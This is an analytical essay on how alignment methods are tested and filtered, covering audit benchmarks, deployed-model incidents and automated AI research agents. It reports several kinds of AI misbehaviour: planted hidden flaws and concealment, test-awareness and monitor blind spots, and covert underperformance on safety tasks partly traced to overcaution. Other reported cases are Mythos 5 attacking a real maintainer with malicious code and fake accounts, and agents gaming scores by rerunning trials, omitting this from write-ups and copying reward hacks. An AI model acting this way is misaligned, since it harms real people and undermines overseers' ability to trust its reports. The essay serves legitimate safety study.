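Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the investigator. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on either sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which also penalised confessions directly. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

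With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another AI write varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity did less well. One meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models often reported having problems they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. Some tools that had looked good when tested alone didn't help the agent. Results like these penalize tool developers, because anyone can see when a tool did worse than conversation alone.

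The results also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the flaw. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models but 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on sample conversations and penalised for admitting the flaw. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with conversation alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

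Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a serious flaw and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If an audit that catches 58% of flaws finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to about 9.5%. If the audit catches only 22%, the chance falls only to about 16%. Developers don't know which rate applies to a new model, because they don't know how any flaw in it would have arisen.

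A detection tool has to clear harmless models as well as catch flawed ones, or developers will soon ignore it. AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because all 56 of its models have a planted flaw and the agent always has to make ten guesses. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed harmless decoys with models that concealed their abilities. Their auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five after getting more powerful methods.

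Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this kind of narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, whereas a flaw from ordinary training might be more diffuse. Their main results also come from a single base model. So these tests are good at exposing tools that fail even on planted flaws, but a high score is only moderate evidence that a tool would work on natural ones.

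### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe the filter most like a capabilities contest in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures for which researchers already had tests, including deception, sycophancy, unsupported claims, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce it in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion weights. The agents worked for up to 48 hours and shared their results and code. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

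The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

If a model's honesty score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. It is therefore hard to score well by fixing only the easiest test. The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know about an additional hidden benchmark.

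For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also helped in larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and in nearly all of the open-ended audits, where another AI invented scenarios to provoke the failure. When the agents worked against only one benchmark, their gains didn't carry over in this way. Several different measures were much more reliable than one, as in capabilities research.

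The researchers also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas. In a separate test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

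Rejecting a bad method here takes only half an hour of computing, and the other agents can see its low score. Cheating was uncommon, with 39 confirmed cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three. This is again the problem of choosing the best of many noisy results, except that these agents exploited the noise on purpose.

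The check for side effects was much weaker. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but they used so few test questions that they could detect only large drops. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these falls could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. So the methods probably made the models worse at following instructions, which is itself an alignment failure and the one that human feedback became popular for fixing.

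In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score in an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its examples, and Anthropic's own training had to deal with many problems besides these ten.

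Chen and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to alignment research that lacks clear measures. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Failures that appear only after days of work would be much slower to study, and the agents can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

### Known failures in weak models

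Critics can accept all these results and still object that they concern known failures in models too weak to hide them. A method could pass every test and then fail in a stronger model in a way nobody had seen before.

The objection doesn't apply equally to all four filters. Attackers often find failures that a defence's inventors hadn't imagined, and customers sometimes do too. Researchers trained the models in AuditBench to hide their flaws, and they do. But that experiment is also the best evidence for the objection, because nearly all of the tools stopped helping when the researchers used the training that made models hardest to investigate. Nobody knows how well the tools would work against a model that had developed its own way of hiding its flaws.

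Carlsmith accepts much of this. The record of normal science is reassuring partly because cells and planets don't try to sabotage the scientists who study them. If an AI might be scheming, researchers need much stricter checks on its behaviour and on any research it produces. Carlsmith thought the models available when the essay appeared were quite unlikely to be scheming, but later models may behave differently.

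Defenders can reply that capabilities filters also began with narrow tests. No one seems to have made this reply outright, though *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* comes close in pointing out that capabilities researchers rely on proxies too. The NanoGPT speedrun couldn't show whether Muon would help much larger models, and people found out by trying it on them. On this view, alignment tests are at an early stage, and dismissing them because they don't yet cover everything would be a mistake.

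Researchers came to trust narrow tests of capabilities by later comparing them with results from larger models. Alignment researchers could build a similar record. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict which failures will appear in the next generation of models, using only what developers knew about the current one. Researchers could use past generations to measure how often such forecasts came true. If tests on one generation regularly predicted failures in the next, developers would have good reason to trust those tests for the next model of a similar kind.

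Even a good record would include only the failures that people eventually noticed. Tests of Muon didn't have this problem, because the small and large tests both measured loss, and an optimizer can't behave differently because someone is watching. But if a model successfully hid a failure, the record would show the model as not having it, and a forecaster using that record would learn to expect that its successors wouldn't have it either.

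## What deployed models have revealed about alignment methods

Companies release models before anyone knows how far to trust the tests. Ordinary use can then filter out false alignment claims if three conditions hold (the list is a reconstruction). Somebody has to see the failure, and they have to trace it to a particular method or claim to know what to stop using. The failure also has to be survivable, since people who have lost control of a model can't retrain it. For example, an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering was quickly noticed and easy to withdraw, but the company blamed a combination of changes rather than any one of them.

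### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler rival

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out what it is doing. Their tools could help detect failures that don't show in behaviour, such as a model concealing its aims.

When a language model reads a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts and mostly didn't find them. They concluded that combinations of neurons stand for concepts. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

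A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to untangle these mixtures. It approximates the activations x as a weighted sum of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, from a very large dictionary:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In the basic version the weights f can't be negative, and training makes this quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

A sparse autoencoder's training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on large weights, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Researchers hoped that each remaining weight would track one concept that a person could name. Early results looked very good, and according to Astral Codex Ten, tens of millions of dollars went into the field. An early progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals.

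In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team later tested whether the autoencoder could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). They compared two probes. The first was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. It needs only labelled examples and very little compute. The second probe used the autoencoder's weights f instead of the raw activations.

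The ordinary probes detected harmful prompts almost perfectly, and the autoencoder-based ones did worse. The team had a reasonable argument for expecting the opposite. If most of the harmful prompts in the training data happen to be long, an ordinary probe may learn to flag long prompts and then fail on short ones. A probe that can use only a few readable features should be less likely to learn such accidental patterns. Because of the probe results and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

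*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader set of comparisons. Autoencoders first seemed helpful for spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations, but simple methods did about as well. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that the researchers, who had wanted the autoencoders to win, were repeatedly fooled by promising results until they looked hard for a strong baseline. Relying on weak baselines is the same mistake that filled the literature with optimizers that beat a badly tuned AdamW. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

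### Selection by what measure?

This looks a lot like field-level selection. Researchers compared a popular method with one that needed fewer resources, using a task that mattered, and some of the people most invested in the popular method cut back their work on it. An experiment was enough to show the problem before any deployed model had failed, but only because somebody chose a practical task.

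Researchers have often judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstruct a model's activations. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Researchers who chose designs by reconstruction error could therefore have kept reducing that error without getting much closer to the true features.

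The negative results refute the fairly narrow claim that autoencoders beat simpler tools at detection. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out other uses. The broader theory is also still in dispute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for tangled neurons and that most neurons in large language models have one main function. thezvi discusses this argument in *I Can See Everything* and considers the work solid but some of the excitement overdone. If Cammarata is right, many researchers spent years on a tool for a problem that was much smaller than they thought.

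Nanda's team has also changed how it chooses its work more generally. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a move towards proxy tasks that bear on important safety problems and can be tested on current models. This selects for methods that are useful now, but it doesn't show that a fuller explanation of neural networks is impossible. A correct method that needs five more years of work could fail every such task until then.

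Monitoring deployed models with a detection tool is a weak test of the tool, because staff see its false alarms but usually don't see its misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million transcripts contain serious misbehaviour. One monitor flags 1,000 transcripts, of which 90 are bad. Another flags 60, of which 50 are bad. Staff who read the flagged transcripts will find the first monitor wrong 91% of the time and the second wrong 17% of the time. They may well keep the second, though it misses 50 bad transcripts and the first misses 10. To measure the misses, they would have to plant known cases or search a sample of the unflagged transcripts.

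### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

Anthropic also makes claims about whole models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that Mythos 5 and an unreleased model could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. Part of the argument is that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, the company raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" because of behaviour in tests. In one experiment, Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent.

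Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

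If METR is right about the reason, the absence of a catastrophe says very little about alignment methods. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerously misaligned, and let c be the probability that such a model would have caused a catastrophe by now. Assume that an aligned model never causes one. After a period without a catastrophe, the probability of misalignment becomes

p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

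Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and it runs without causing a catastrophe. If the model is so weak that it would have had only a 1% chance of causing one if misaligned, the probability that it is misaligned falls only to 19.8%. If that chance was 50%, the probability falls to about 11%, and if it was 90%, to about 2.4%. So a clean record becomes convincing only after people have run models that probably would have caused a catastrophe if misaligned. Researchers can put an optimizer through a test it may well fail because the worst likely outcome is a wasted run. Collecting a more informative record of this kind for alignment means accepting a greater risk of catastrophe, so people should be less willing to do it.

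Limited capability is also only a temporary reason for reassurance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. As c rises, developers will need better evidence than past safety that p is small.

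### An attack on real people

Smaller failures are more informative because people survive them and can study what happened. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model exceeded the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

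AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. The attack caused no real-world harm, so the failure was both visible and survivable. It also disproved the assumption that alignment training makes explicit instructions against social engineering unnecessary. AISI hadn't given the models such instructions, and Cyber Daily quotes the institute as saying it had not been clear "that such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". AISI had also set up the tests incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme tactics.

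Tracing the failure further was much harder. In work for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation offline, as described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it about the plan.

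After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. Someone who tested Mythos 5 only by asking questions would have concluded that it understood the limits.

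Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they couldn't check this without details of how Anthropic had trained the model. The test conditions also contributed to the incident. According to The Record, AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled it "to some degree".

Anthropic's account of its own incidents has been no more specific. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin notes that the company told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals, and later backed away from that explanation. In September, Anthropic wrote that many of the behaviours had "changed considerably as our training has evolved", according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude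 agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. That may be true, but other developers can't learn from it which part of the training to copy or avoid.

### Better behaviour or better recognition?

Some newer models did much better in the recreated situation. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 produced no attacks for Järviniemi and colleagues to analyse. But it also mentioned more often that its alignment might be under test, and models that mention this generally don't attack, so the researchers think recognising the test may explain part of the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

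The attack rate can't settle the question by itself. Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises an alignment test. If it recognises the test in a fraction r of runs and attacks in a fraction a of the others, the observed rate is (1 − r) × a. In this invented example, two very different models get the same score:

| Model | Recognises the test | Attacks when it doesn't | Observed attack rate |
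|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 80% | 72% |
| Newer model, better behaved | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Newer model, better at recognising tests | 90% | 80% | 8% |

Counting only the runs in which the model doesn't mention a test may not solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the remaining runs may be unusual in other ways. GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of this experiment.

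A model that recognizes a simulation may attack less because it thinks researchers are judging its conduct, but it may also attack more because it thinks nobody is real. Mythos 5 often stated that its targets were simulated and used this to justify attacking them. A September post on AISI's blog reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models, so newer models aren't always better on this measure.

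AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people. Good behaviour deserves more suspicion if the model has noticed the test. Anthropic concedes that models may notice tests more often than it can detect, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

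More realistic tests would help, and interpretability might too. Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the case studies that influenced Nanda. If researchers can identify the internal activity that goes with recognising a test, they can suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. This would give interpretability tools another practical use, although researchers would still have to show that they had suppressed only the recognition.

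### How long the verdicts took

Some failures take months to discover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

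| Claim or event | Time taken | What the evidence settled |
|---|---|---|
| Muon trains models faster than AdamW | 11 months from its first speedrun record to the large comparisons | It helps in many settings; the size of the gain is still in dispute |
| Sparse autoencoders are useful for detecting harmful prompts | About two years from the early excitement to Google DeepMind's test | Simpler probes did better on this task |
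| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real system | About seven months before Anthropic found out | The attack happened; no single training method is known to be responsible |
| Mythos 5 attacked a real project | About three months from detection to AISI's investigation | Other models behave similarly; the cause in training is unknown |

Sparse autoencoders took longer to evaluate than Muon, but the result was arguably just as clear. In both cases, researchers could swap one method for another, keep the task the same and compare scores. A speedrun contestant can do this in minutes. AISI could change what Mythos 5 read, but it couldn't retrain the model with one part of its alignment training removed and rerun the July scenario.

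Anthropic could train two copies of a model, at least a smaller one, that differ in a single alignment method, put both through the recreated attack and publish the difference. This would help considerably in tracing the failure, and the main obstacles are secrecy and cost. The comparison would still mislead if the method had mostly taught one copy to recognise the test.

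## Whether either filter keeps up when AI agents do the research

AISI took about three months to investigate one attack by Mythos 5. An AI agent can try dozens of ideas in a day, so a company that wants to train agents to do better research can't wait three months to evaluate each one. Capabilities research has a similar problem, because its most convincing test, the frontier training run, is also slow.

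### Why companies can't train agents on frontier runs

Companies train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which takes many scored attempts. Suppose an automated researcher needs 10,000 scored projects for its training, and its developer completes four frontier training runs a year. If scoring each project took one of those runs, training the researcher would take 2,500 years.

Putting more projects into each run wouldn't solve the problem. If a new model includes 50 of the agent's changes and turns out better than expected, that one result wouldn't show which changes helped. The developer would need about 50 runs with different combinations to separate the effects, even if the effects simply added up, which they usually don't.

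The same delay makes it hard to measure how good agents are at research. In a July note, METR (2026) calls progress in finished models "intrinsically a lagging metric", because nobody can observe it until a model has the new abilities. Working out the agents' share of that progress would also require estimating how much came from human researchers and from extra computing power.

The field can still discard an agent's bad methods later, but that is too late to guide the agent's training. Developers therefore need faster proxies in capabilities research too, as *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* predicted.

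### Small runs as a substitute

Capabilities researchers have a good proxy in the loss from small training runs. At the record time of 77 seconds, one eight-chip machine could finish about 1,100 speedrun attempts a day, ignoring start-up time. A developer who ran each test eight times to reduce noise could still test about 140 changes a day. If the DataDecide result is typical, these tests are also fairly informative, since results from small models identified the better of two data recipes about 80% of the time.

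METR used the speedrun to test six AI models as researchers, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Each run started from a record set in March 2026 and had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but careful checking showed their gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that human contestants spend about $2,500 worth of time on each 1% improvement. The test let METR tell which models had found real improvements without judging how good their ideas sounded.

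Checks on agents' results have to be strict. On the track where Prime Intellect ran its agents, the public leaderboard had accepted the tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass the company's own check. The 40-step difference is twice what the company later gained from its organised round of removals. A developer who rewarded agents under the leaderboard's looser rule could end up rewarding a lot of luck.

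Fast tests exist for post-training as well. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on one chip to improve a small pretrained model. The best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers released.

In an April analysis, METR (2026) points out that the speedrun's records show only the ideas that worked, and that nobody knows how faster progress in pretraining would combine with the rest of AI research. Agents trained on small runs might also specialize in tricks that work only on small models. But a developer would probably notice this when it tried the tricks on larger models, and could then change the proxy.

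### What alignment offers instead

Researchers can put a number on some alignment questions, as Chen and colleagues did with their ten known failures. Another example comes from an Anthropic experiment that The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how a weak model can teach a stronger one to recognise the better of two chat answers, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was

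gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's full potential − teacher's score)

A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches its full potential scores 1. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000.

Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and got a 0.5-point improvement, indistinguishable from noise. The agents had worked with open models of 0.5 billion and 4 billion weights, and the company says the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they are given. They had also repeatedly tried to game the score.

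Many capabilities methods also pass a small test and then fail a larger one, so this result doesn't show that alignment is special. Here the filter seems to have worked. Anthropic could run the larger test because the question still had a measurable answer in the larger model. It couldn't run such a test on a claim about how a model would behave if nobody could correct it.

For questions without a measurable answer, a developer can ask people or AI systems to judge the research. AI judges are quick enough for training, but Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) warn in *ResearchGym* that agents can game them and that their verdicts poorly match the results of running the code. *ResearchGym* therefore takes five published papers, removes the method each one proposed, and scores an agent by running the replacement it builds. This works for papers with numerical results, but it again leaves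 out the fuzzy tasks.

### Ten times as many candidates

Agents also increase the number of ideas that need testing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of agents at the company on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that the agents' working time grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which adds that computing power could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

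Frontier runs are too expensive to increase at that rate, so the earlier stages have to reject a larger share of ideas. In the invented example from earlier, small trials passed 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and 260 out of 1,000 claims went on to a company's larger tests. Suppose agents now produce 10,000 claims, but the company can still afford only 260 larger tests. It will have to require a bigger measured gain for a claim to pass the small trials. The table assumes that errors in the measured gain follow a normal distribution and that the later stages work as before.

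| Claims entering the small trials | True claims sent on | False claims sent on | True claims left after the frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, of which 100 are true | 80 | 180 | 58 |
| 10,000, of which 1,000 are true | 205 | 55 | 148 |
| 10,000, of which 100 are true | 37 | 223 | 27 |

If the agents' ideas are as good as the old ones, the field ends up with more than twice as many working methods as before, even though the small trials now throw out about 80% of the true claims. If the extra 9,000 claims are all false, it ends up with fewer than half as many, because false claims that pass the small trials by luck take up places in the larger tests. In all three cases, fewer than one false claim survives to the end, so someone who looked only at the finished models wouldn't notice that working methods had been lost.

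More accurate small trials would prevent some true claims from being wrongly rejected, and agents can help run them. Agents have already helped check more than 2,000 ICML papers. At OpenAI, they succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 35% of tasks that involve launching them. Repeating trials more often uses more chips, so a company may have to choose between testing more ideas and testing each one properly.

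Alignment research may instead be limited by expert attention, because someone has to judge whether a result means what its author thinks it means.

### Two papers that their judges rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated agents' research using a method that required a lot of expert attention. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, one question per agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to AI models, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results, a method the team calls shadow evaluation.

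They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, debugging their machines and running hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data, then presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

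In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. However, it listed the serious faults alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

A reliable AI reviewer could be a very useful training signal, but Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether this one recognised quality or just rejected everything, because both papers it reviewed were bad. Ordinary peer review wouldn't be a much better signal. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

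Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have released stronger models since. Two of the researchers also acknowledge in an accompanying essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced how they did the work.

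### A question with a score

Epoch AI gave agents an easier kind of question, one with a numerical answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. For comparison, Owen and Bye used SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its previous mistakes. SDPO was already public, but neither agent had seen it.

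GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would raise their best score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

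Newer models did not match SDPO either, although their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution.

This was one task, and a different method might have been easier to rediscover, but it shows the value of a score that other people can recompute. Owen and Bye had the training runs, so they could subtract the effects of luck and lost time. Someone with only the write-ups would have read detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did very little.

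### What running the code catches

A much larger study on the research site alphaXiv, described by Times Higher Education, supports the same conclusion. For 12 weeks, 936 agents worked on topics such as post-training and interpretability. People chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and published 936 studies. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and reproducibility detail but lower for novelty. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human ones.

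The high marks for rigour call for some caution. When the evaluation used only the text, agents often overstated null results and overlooked errors in their code. In the final week, one of the laboratories started a journal for the agents' work, and running the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they only read the papers. The agents also corrected their own errors in public quite often, so reviewers didn't have to find them all.

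Agents can run code in bulk with little effort, so this is one of the better ways to handle the large number of candidates. But it checks only part of a paper. In the shadow evaluations, the agents supplied scripts that reproduced all their results, but their graders objected to the choice of data and to the conclusions, problems that rerunning the scripts would not have revealed.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

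The calculations with several stages assume that the stages make mistakes independently, but agents that read one another's work may all make the same mistake. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

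When agents running a small OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where submissions had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading among AI agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing another agent's cheat, which the record nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to two after a second. But once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

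The set-up made copying unusually likely, because no honest solution could pass the test and the record contained code that did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so developers may be able to train models not to copy cheats.

Teams of research agents often share a record of their work, as did the agents that Chen and colleagues assigned to alignment failures. Failed methods normally become less common in a field, but a rejected trick that stays in the record is still a working example for the next agent. If ten agents copy it, their ten good scores amount to one piece of evidence. In capabilities research, a larger training run will often expose the trick because the loss won't fall as expected. If agents doing alignment research have learned to please a judge,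 there may be no later test that reveals this.

### Researchers who try less hard on some topics

When a trial fails, people usually conclude that the method was weak or that someone made a mistake. If an AI agent did the work, it may also have underperformed without telling anyone. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did this on safety research. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* explains that the paired tasks had the same technical content and differed only in details such as names and comments.

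OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research. Most of the gap disappeared when the company excluded runs in which the model's reasoning contained even brief ethical doubts, so excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Some safety research looks suspicious, such as training a model to evade a monitor.

Whatever the motive, the filter produces more false negatives. Suppose an agent normally implements a good method well enough to pass a small trial 80% of the time, and that this falls to 50% for safety work, in the same proportion as OpenAI's scores. One trial would then reject 50% of good methods instead of 20%, and two independent trials would both reject 25% instead of 4%. But if the second agent has the same doubts as the first, a second trial may add very little, and both agents will report that the method doesn't work. One OpenAI researcher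 made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by models, then advanced quickly after switching to a different model.

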